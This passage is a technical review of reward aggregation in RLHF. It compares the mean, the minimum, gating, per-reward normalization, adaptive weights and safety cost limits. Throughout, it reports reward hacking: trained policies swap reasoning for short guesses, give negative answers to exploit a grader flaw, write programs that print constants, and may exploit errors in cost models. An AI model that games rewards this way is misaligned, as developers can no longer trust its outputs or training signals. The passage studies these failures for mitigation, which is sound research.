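One response is to compare each group's outcome with the best it could have had. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) aims to give every group a welfare comparable to that best. If one group has 0.45 out of a possible 0.5, it is at 90% of its best, while a group with 0.6 out of a possible 0.95 is at 63%. Using the minimum would help the first group because its score is lower, even though the second is further from its best.

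Another option is to choose a rule between the sum and the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of rules with a parameter p like the one above, and proves that max-min training corresponds to p = −∞. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which is about whose feedback to collect, adds a weight for each group. It proves that, under certain conditions, the max-min allocation is optimal whatever the weights are once its own parameter is low enough. A developer who wants group size or urgency to count therefore needs a rule that isn't too close to the minimum.

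### When compensation is acceptable

Letting a high score make up for a low one is most reasonable when the criteria are all evidence of one quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a checklist like an exam, in which each answer is evidence of the student's ability. Missing one criterion lowers the estimate of quality, and meeting others can raise it again. They weight each criterion by how well it distinguishes good responses from bad ones, instead of assigning it fixed points.

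Letting a high score make up for a low one is also reasonable when more of anything useful improves the response. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine and 11 in science but raised it by 16 in writing. It also beat ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test of research questions where broad coverage is part of the goal. Users may also accept a slightly longer answer if it is clearer, and a sum can represent that trade as long as both qualities stay within a tolerable range.

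A developer can decide whether other scores should make up for failing a criterion by asking whether an expert would reject a response for that failure alone. A physician would reject advice that fails to send a patient with a suspected heart attack to hospital, however well it explains diet and exercise, so points for diet and exercise shouldn't offset the omission. The physician wouldn't reject good emergency advice for leaving out a reminder to drink water, so the score for that criterion can be added to the others.

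## Why does training sometimes abandon the harder goal?

Training can abandon the harder goal when an easier one earns reward more reliably. The mean of a correctness score and a brevity score gives a short wrong answer as much credit as a long correct one, so a policy that is often wrong can earn more by guessing. The minimum gives neither answer any credit, and in several experiments the policy still ended up guessing. Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct worked much better.

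### A model with two rewards

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) explains the problem with a small mathematical model. A response scores 0 or 1 on a main goal, such as correctness, and 0 or 1 on a side goal, such as brevity. The policy can guess, reason or do neither. A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. Reasoning produces a short, correct answer with the same probability η, and otherwise a long answer that is correct with probability ρ. Doing neither always scores 0 on both goals.

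Let f(1,0) be the combined score for a correct long answer, f(0,1) for a short wrong one, and f(0,0) for an answer that is neither correct nor short. The theorem covers rules that treat the two rewards alike, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1), and that give more for one success than for none. The mean is one such rule. With probability η, guessing and reasoning both earn the full score. Otherwise, guessing always earns f(0,1), while reasoning earns the same amount only with probability ρ. On average, guessing therefore beats reasoning by

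(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · ( f(1,0) − f(0,0) ),

which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1.

If ρ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, reasoning gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10% of the time. But when the scores are averaged, reasoning earns 0.505 and guessing earns 0.55, because reasoning sometimes earns nothing and guessing never does.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update drives the share of guesses towards 100%, however rarely the policy guesses at first. In one calculation, the policy started with 45% reasoning and 5% guessing. Reasoning became more common at first, but guessing then passed 99% after about 10,000 updates. The proof describes average updates on a single prompt, and guessing can take much longer to dominate when η or ρ is close to 1.

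Whether this outcome is a failure depends on how much the developer values correctness relative to brevity. If correctness is worth nine times as much, reasoning is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19, so training has gone badly wrong. Taking the mean weights the two equally, which makes guessing the better choice, but few developers value them equally.

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum because the minimum gives a short wrong answer the same score as complete failure, which makes f(1,0) − f(0,0) zero. Guessing no longer has an advantage over reasoning, but both earn η on average, so reasoning has no advantage either. In this model, the minimum reinforces whichever of the two is more common at the start. If no answer can satisfy both goals, every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing.

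### Correctness and brevity

Li and colleagues tested these predictions by training two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. Answers under 200 tokens earned the brevity reward. The next table gives results on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of four. The gate in the last row gives credit for brevity only to correct answers.

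| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: average tokens | 1.7B: correct and short | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: average tokens | 4B: correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.6% | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Mean | 0.138 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 · correctness + 0.1 · brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 15.4% | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
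| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The untrained models score poorly partly because Li and colleagues cut answers off at 512 tokens, and many ran up to that limit.

When trained with the mean, both policies learned to give only the answer, in about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the small model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered 1 with no working. The model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The model trained with the gate also got it right, with shorter working.

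The minimum produced the same bare answers. A guess is always short and occasionally right, so it sometimes gets the joint reward. The small model's guesses were correct and short 12.5% of the time, while the correctness-only model's careful answers were only 4.3% of the time, because most were too long. The small model's accuracy rose only from 12.5% on one try to 14.2% over four, which suggests that it usually repeated the same guess.

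Yet the policy trained with the gate gave short correct answers more often than the one trained with the minimum, 16.4% against 12.5% on the small model and 33.2% against 20.5% on the larger one. So a policy existed that scored higher under the minimum, and training with the minimum didn't find it. Training with the mean failed for a different reason, because the guessing policy did score higher under the mean, averaging 0.56 on the small model against 0.42 for the gate's policy.

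Training with the minimum probably got stuck because the minimum gives no credit for partial progress. Before training, the small model was correct 6.8% of the time, but only 0.6% of its answers were both correct and short. About nine in ten of its correct answers therefore earned nothing under the minimum, so the policy got little reward for learning to solve problems before it learned to solve them briefly. The argument for requiring every quality at once is about which responses are best, but a rule that ranks responses sensibly can still be hard to learn from.

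The minimum worked better with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues gave these models problems they could already solve about half the time, and set the brevity limit at 128 tokens. Policies trained with the minimum learned to reason within the limit and were correct on 55% to 62% of single tries. The gate reached 66% and 63%, and training on correctness alone reached 77% with both models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, even the mean's accuracy stayed in the same range as the minimum's. Collapse therefore seems less likely when a policy can already produce answers that meet both goals.

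### A side goal that conflicts with correctness

Li and colleagues also tried a side goal that rewarded giving a negative number as the final answer. This goal almost always conflicts with correctness, because the right answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. The reward imitates a flaw in an automatic grader.

| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: negative answers |
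|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Mean | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 · correctness + 0.1 · negative answer | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Gate | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The mean failed on both models, the minimum only on the larger one, and the small side weight only on the smaller one. Under the minimum, every response to a problem with a positive answer scores zero, so the policy can learn only from the few problems with negative answers. It loses no reward by giving a negative answer to all the others. With Llama models, pass@4 under the minimum fell to 0.083 and 0.235, compared with more than 0.92 for correctness-only training.

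A collapse can also come late in training. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the mean kept accuracy within 2% of the correctness-only run for most of the 500 steps. Accuracy then fell to 4%, while the correctness-only run ended at 71%. A developer who tested the mean in a shorter run would have judged it safe.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

On the small model with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues found that giving the side goal less weight only delayed the drop in accuracy. Every side weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually led to almost 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%.

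The cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose GRPO draws eight answers to a hard problem, none of them correct and two of them short. With a weight of w on brevity, the short answers score w and the others score 0. The average is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so the short answers get a training signal of

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = +1.73,

and the long ones get −0.58. The weight cancels, so the policy learns to be short just as strongly at w = 0.001 as at w = 1. The weight can make a difference only in groups that contain a correct answer, and such groups become rarer as the policy guesses more.

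In the mathematical model, when no answer could meet both goals and ρ was 0.2 or lower, training settled on the side goal even if it had a thousandth of the main goal's weight. This happened even when the policy initially favoured the main goal 85% of the time. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for the easy ones may fail on the hard ones.

Leaving out the division would restore the weight's effect. In the model, training then favors the main goal if the side goal's weight is less than ρ times the main goal's weight. For hard problems, the side goal's weight would still have to be very small. Li and colleagues tried the version without division only with equal weights, and training collapsed on both Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found another risk when they left out the division while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools. The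 model's tool use was nearly as accurate as with ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the required format.

Liu and colleagues found that weights had little effect in mathematics too. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

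### Giving credit for the side goal only after the main goal

Li and colleagues call their gate Trust-Anchored Gating. With correctness as the main reward P and brevity as the side reward A, its formula is

P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much brevity adds to a correct answer. The table compares it with the mean and the minimum on the four possible outcomes, using λ = 1 as in the main experiments.

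| Outcome | Mean | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate differs from the minimum only in the third row, where a correct long answer gets half the full score. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, reasoning now scores 0.505 and guessing scores 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that the policy in their model converges on reasoning from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as reasoning has some chance of producing a correct long answer. A wrong answer always gets the lowest possible score, so GRPO never reinforces it.

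Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 had little effect on the small model's single-try accuracy, which stayed between 25% and 28%. Accuracy was 31% with correctness-only training and 12% with the mean.

The gate also worked for programs, where the side reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. Under the mean, some policies learned to write programs that printed a constant without reading the input. Pass@4 under the mean was 0.096 for the small Qwen model and 0.350 for the larger one. Under the gate it was 0.355 and 0.595, slightly above correctness-only training, and the programs ran 11% to 14% faster on average. Li and colleagues didn't test the minimum on this task.

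The gate still lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 percentage points in the brevity experiment, compared with correctness-only training. With the gate, about 39% of the small model's answers were short and wrong, whereas only 11% of the correctness-only model's answers were short at all. The gate gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but a policy that learns to shorten its correct answers may also shorten its attempts at problems that need more work.

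A developer must also know which goal comes first. Li and colleagues propose a test that trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward that moves its copy least from the original, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the model towards strange outputs. The test picked correctness in every setting they tried. However, a reward that gave every response the same score would cause no movement and always win, so the test can't replace a developer's judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what the developer wants.

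The formula can include several side rewards, and it worked in an experiment that combined correctness, brevity and negative answers. But the proof covers only two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and the method needs a single main goal, so it offers no guidance if correctness and safety are both essential.

Liu and colleagues had already tested nearly the same rule. They added the correctness reward to a length reward that counted only for correct answers. The total is twice the gate's score at λ = 1, and GRPO's division removes the factor of two. With GRPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% but didn't improve it on four other sets of mathematics problems. The share of AIME answers over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. The original length reward had lowered AIME accuracy by only about 5 points, so the problem was milder than in Li and colleagues' experiments.

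### Normalizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO, a method from Ichihara and colleagues, corrects for differences in spread by standardizing each reward before adding them together. It also worked in English-to-Chinese translation. Before training, 14.7% of a Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. That share rose to 68.7% after training with ordinary GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. A direct penalty for writing in another language worked even better, reducing the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO.

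Standardizing doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty. In the group of eight wrong answers, correctness contributes nothing because it doesn't vary, while the two short answers still get +1.73 for brevity. When Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on the two Qwen models, pass@4 was 0.151 and 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.033 and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward, about as bad as the mean. Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO never forms a single combined reward. In their calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, guessing took over when η was below 0.18. Above that, the result depended on where the policy started.

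Ichihara and colleagues themselves warn that giving standardized rewards equal weight can be a problem when one goal matters more than another, as safety matters more than style. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, standardizes each reward and then applies weights. It finally rescales across the whole batch, so the weight doesn't cancel when every answer in a group is wrong.

GDPO still learned the easier reward first. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. Final accuracy on AIME was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. GDPO therefore shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't make the model better at these problems.

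Adding the gate to GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the original 85.6%. Separate normalization and a gate solve different problems, so a developer can use both.

### Weights that change during training

A developer who watches only the total reward can miss the collapse. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on the sum of three rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2.

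With equal weights, a wrong answer in the right format and within the length limit earns 2 points, while a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy learns format and length first because they give more frequent feedback. As its answers become short and wrong, fewer groups contain a correct answer to learn from, which makes recovery harder.

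Their remedy is to recalculate the weights during training from running averages of each reward. In the mathematics experiments, each reward's priority was the product of three terms:

- shortfall: s(5 · (average of all the rewards − this reward's average))
- volatility: 1 + (this reward's standard deviation / its average)
- progress: s(−5 · this reward's recent change).

Here s(z) = log(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows as z rises. A reward therefore gets a higher priority if it is lower than the others, varies more or has stopped improving. Dividing each priority by the average priority gives weights that average 1.

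Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.4, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. The accuracy weight is then about 2.43, and the format and length weights are about 0.29 each. A correct answer that fails the format and length tests now earns 2.43, while a wrong answer that passes both earns 0.57.

The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. Scores are out of 100.

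| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights gave the highest accuracy but lowered the format and length scores by about 25 points compared with equal weights. The average of the three scores also fell, so adaptive weights are better only if accuracy matters most. On AIME, only 43% of answers had the right format. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, which can hit the length limit before the model closes the required tags.

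Fixed weights that favoured accuracy also helped here, unlike in many of Li and colleagues' runs. One plausible reason is that this model could solve more than half of the test problems before training. More groups would therefore have contained a correct answer, allowing the weights to affect what the model learned.

The training algorithm also mattered. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO. Much of the original loss of accuracy therefore came from combining equal weights with GRPO. The main results come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

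Adaptive weights didn't always sacrifice the easier reward. In a task that required answering questions and citing sources, they raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. Fixed weights can encourage failures like one described by Yuan and colleagues, in which a response cited a document naming Rob Davies, the correct answer, but described the government department without naming him. Adaptive weights improved the average score by less than one point when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

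The method assumes that every reward should get more weight when it falls behind. This could go wrong with Li and colleagues' negative-answer reward. If 30% of answers are correct and 4% are negative, and neither share is changing, the formula gives negative answers about six times as much weight as correct ones. Yuan and colleagues let developers multiply the priorities by fixed preferences, but didn't test rewards that conflict this strongly. The gate avoids the problem because a wrong answer gets no reward, however rare negative answers are.

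## What do thresholds and harm limits teach a policy?

A harm limit teaches a policy to be as helpful as it can while staying within the limit, so what the policy learns depends on which quantity the developer limits. If the developer limits the average harm of all responses, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Counting only the harm above the limit, or only the most harmful share of responses, mostly prevents this and produced safer models in experiments. None of these limits corrects errors in the harm scores.

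### Llama 2's cutoff

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes an early gate of this kind. One reward model scored each response for helpfulness and another for safety, both from 0 to 1. The policy's reward was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

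On an ordinary prompt, being more helpful doesn't raise the reward for a response with a safety score of 0.10, and being safer doesn't raise it for one with a score of 0.30. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness never counts, so a blunt refusal earns a higher reward than a careful and useful answer whenever the safety model scores the refusal even slightly higher.

On Meta's safety test set, the cutoff had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an ordinary prompt, those missed responses would have received the helpfulness score as if they were safe.

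Like the earlier gate that gave failing responses a zero, this one could rank a failing response above one that passed. Before training, Meta converted the applicable score to log-odds, which put both scores on one scale. A response that fails with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.8, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9. Subtracting a constant from the reward of every failing response would prevent this misranking.

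### A limit on average cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, where a higher cost means more harm. The cost model learned from comparisons and from labels that marked single responses as harmful or harmless. Comparisons alone would have left the boundary between harmful and harmless responses arbitrary, but the labels set it at zero.

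Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the limit applies to every possible response, and a language model gives almost any text some small probability. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

maximize the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit.

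The policy trains on reward − λ · cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives an explicit update. After each step, the logarithm of λ changes by

α · λ · (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed and the average is a moving one.

λ is the weight on harm, as in a weighted sum, but training keeps changing λ until the policy meets the limit. Suppose the policy can give either a harmful response with a reward of 4 and a harm score of 5, or a harmless one with a reward of 1 and a harm score of −3. Each response's total is its reward minus λ times its harm score. At λ = 0.3 the harmful response totals 2.5 and the harmless one 1.9. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 1.5 and 2.5, so the policy learns to prefer the harmless one.

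Dai and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new preference data each time. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and found the final model more helpful. Part of the improvement probably came from the prompts that red-teamers added from the second round on. In a separate comparison, the researchers tried seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but letting λ change during training improved the model more than either.

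*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the policy's weights.

### Why an average is too lenient

Suppose three responses have harm scores of −3, −3 and +5, where a positive score means the response is harmful. Their average is −0.33, which meets a limit of zero even though one of the three responses is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

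If harmful responses earn more reward, a policy trained to be as helpful as possible will give them as often as the limit allows. In the example with rewards of 4 and 1, the harmful response earns 3 points more than the harmless one. With a limit of zero on the average harm score, the best policy gives the harmful response 37.5% of the time, because 0.375 · 5 − 0.625 · 3 = 0. Lowering the limit to −2 reduces the share to 12.5%. But if the harmless response were even safer, with a harm score of −10 instead of −3, a limit of zero would allow the harmful response two thirds of the time.

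Peng and colleagues' remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost:

reward − λ · max(cost, 0).

The costs −3, −3 and +5 now average 1.67, because the safe responses count as zero. The multiplier grows in proportion to this average, up to a cap, and never falls. In the earlier example, the harmful response stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.6, however safe the other responses are. In practice, the researchers trained on helpfulness alone when a response's cost was zero or less, and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost otherwise.

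The table compares this rectified method with Safe RLHF. The change in helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, starting model | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
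| Llama3.2-3B, starting model | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The fifth row shows compensation in a real model. The average cost was far below zero, yet 23% of the responses were above it.

The GPT-4 column is better evidence for the rectified method than the cost model's column, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the cost model's. The Llama results are a fairer comparison than the Alpaca results because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used the Safe RLHF version that Dai and colleagues had released.

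In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. More training under the average limit did not change the share of harmful responses, but training with the rectified penalty reduced it.

It matters whether the developer drops the negative values before or after averaging. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, average first. Their penalty is

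λ · max(average cost − limit, 0),

with a fixed λ. This makes the multiplier simpler to handle. If the best and worst possible average rewards differ by R, a policy can gain at most R by breaking the limit, so with λ = R/ε the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. But costs of −3, −3 and +5 bring no penalty at all. Pandit and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a limit on every single response would make training brittle. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that penalizing each harmful response is workable, at least for models of this size.

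### Limits on the worst responses

A developer can also limit the average of the highest costs, which is the lower-tail average applied to costs. This is one of the spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages where higher costs never get less weight than lower ones. Equal weights give the mean. In the linear version, the weight rises in equal steps from the lowest cost to the highest. With three responses, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

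| Measure | Costs −3, −3, +5 | Costs −10, −10, +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.33 | −5 |
| Linear spectral measure | 1.44 | −1.67 |
| Mean of the positive parts | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Average of the worst third | 5 | 5 |

With a limit of zero, the linear measure rejects the first set of costs but accepts the second. Any measure that gives weight to the safe responses lets them offset a harmful one if they are safe enough.

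*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measures. Its method sorts the harm scores of the policy's responses into one list and those of the starting model's responses into another, then compares the lists position by position. It adds up the improvements, weighted by position, and requires the total to reach a set amount (10 in the experiments).

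They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each set of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF under a limit of −10 on average cost, using three random seeds. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The version that weighted only the tail reached 97%, and three others that emphasized high costs reached 96%. Equal weights gave 92%, about the same as Safe RLHF, so the gain seems to come from the emphasis on high costs. A version aimed at a single quantile reached only 88% and varied by 10 points between seeds.

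The tail version had a slightly worse average cost than Safe RLHF and lost to it on helpfulness. Most of the 96% versions stayed about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the tail version more harmless than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and less harmless in 24.9%, with the rest ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The version with exponentially growing weights had a larger margin over Safe RLHF, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 19.9%.

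The requirement counts improvements but ignores positions where the policy got worse. Suppose the starting model's costs are −3, −3 and +5 and the trained policy's are −33, −3 and +8. With equal weights, the improvements average 10, which satisfies the requirement even though the harmful response has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such increases in cost vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges. Putting all the weight on the tail limits the problem to responses in the tail.

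Other methods include the worst responses in the training objective instead of setting a limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse training, which maximizes the average reward of the worst share of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces risk aversion on a schedule, as earlier work did to keep such training from getting stuck in poor solutions.

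### Limits with a confidence guarantee

A policy can meet a limit on the responses its developer happened to sample and break it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting aside some prompts for a final test. During training, they apply the limit to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin. They then measure the costs of m responses to the unused prompts and calculate an upper bound on the true average:

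average + t · (standard deviation / √m),

where t depends on the confidence required and is about 1.28 for 90%. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B models in 30 trials at 90% confidence. Every model passed the test, and none broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, which is the maximum the method is meant to guarantee. In a second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, they tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the limits of −9 and −12. Each result in the second experiment comes from a single run.

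The guarantee still applies only to the average harm score. Suppose a policy's responses have a harm score of −3 two thirds of the time and +5 one third of the time. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound on the average would typically be about −0.26, so the policy would pass a limit of zero even though a third of its responses exceed it. More test data would only make the developer more confident in approving it.

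Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the harmful-or-harmless labels that Dai and colleagues used, so an average cost below zero has no fixed meaning. As the researchers acknowledge, the guarantee also assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which attackers have no reason to do.

### Stopping a reward where it stops being reliable

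In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set limits on the rewards themselves. They use the term "proxy point" for the measured reward at which true quality peaks, and they train the policy to reach that point but not exceed it.

Their experiments used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. The best stopping points changed when they considered both rewards together, because the rewards were correlated, so they fitted a surface to the results of several runs and used its highest point to set both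 limits.

The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring the average of each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward had its own multiplier, which could become negative, so a policy that went past a proxy point was penalized for going further. With the same number of preliminary tuning runs, this version produced higher quality than ordinary training with fixed weights. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that maximized both rewards while keeping each below its proxy point did worse, apparently because training was unstable.

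The limits had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimization. Finding them requires some access to true quality, which normally means collecting human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues made the search more efficient by adjusting the limits during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a language model as the reward model and a gold model as the judge. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also covers methods that monitor training for warning signs and stop it before quality collapses.

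These limits apply to averages too. Some replies can go far past the proxy point as long as others fall short of it.

### Do policies gather just inside the line?

The rectified penalty treats a cost of −0.1 and a cost of −10 alike. If riskier responses tend to be more helpful, we would expect a policy's costs to drift up towards zero. Peng and colleagues' averages show no sign of this. Their rectified policies had lower average costs than the Safe RLHF policies, which did get credit for extra safety. This may be because few responses have costs near zero. Dai and colleagues report that their cost model separates responses into two clusters, so a policy that leaves the harmful cluster may land well inside the safe one. The averages could still hide a minority of responses with costs close to zero.

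When the limit applies to the average harm score, that average should settle at the limit. Dai and colleagues saw something like this in their third round, when the model was already safe enough and training mostly preserved its harmlessness instead of increasing it. A policy that settles at a limit can easily end up slightly over it, which may be why Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits in the high-confidence study.

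### Errors in the harm score

A policy gains most from harmful responses that the safety model misses. Under Llama 2's gate, training makes missed responses more likely if they are helpful, and makes the ones the model catches less likely. The share of harmful responses that get past the cutoff could therefore rise above the initial 45%. *Llama 2* doesn't report measuring this, but its safety model was poor at fine distinctions. It picked the safer of two responses 94% of the time when annotators had called one significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference.

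Peng and colleagues' results hint that trained policies may exploit the cost model's errors. Before training, the cost model rated the share of safe Alpaca responses 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4 did. The gap was 39 points after Safe RLHF and 24 points after the rectified method. This evidence is weak because the cost model and GPT-4 rated responses to different prompts.

A cost model can also misclassify harmless responses as harmful. Pandit and colleagues collected a Safe RLHF policy's responses to 1,000 prompts and asked experts to check them. The experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe. It gave a high cost to a refusal to help with social engineering that described it as dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to sensitivity to alarming words and to the comparisons used in training. Five responses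 to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five labels, and a comparison between two harmless responses still pushes one towards a higher cost.

These error rates are hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' tests, in which their cost models classified 85% to 96% of responses correctly. Pandit and colleagues used many prompts with sensitive wording or jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, so their figures probably don't apply to ordinary use. But the figures do suggest that a policy trained against such a model could learn to avoid certain words instead of harm.

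Pandit and colleagues' system used a cost model trained only on labels for single responses. Human judges preferred its policy to Safe RLHF's in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The system also used a different penalty from Safe RLHF's, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the better cost model.

### Needless refusal

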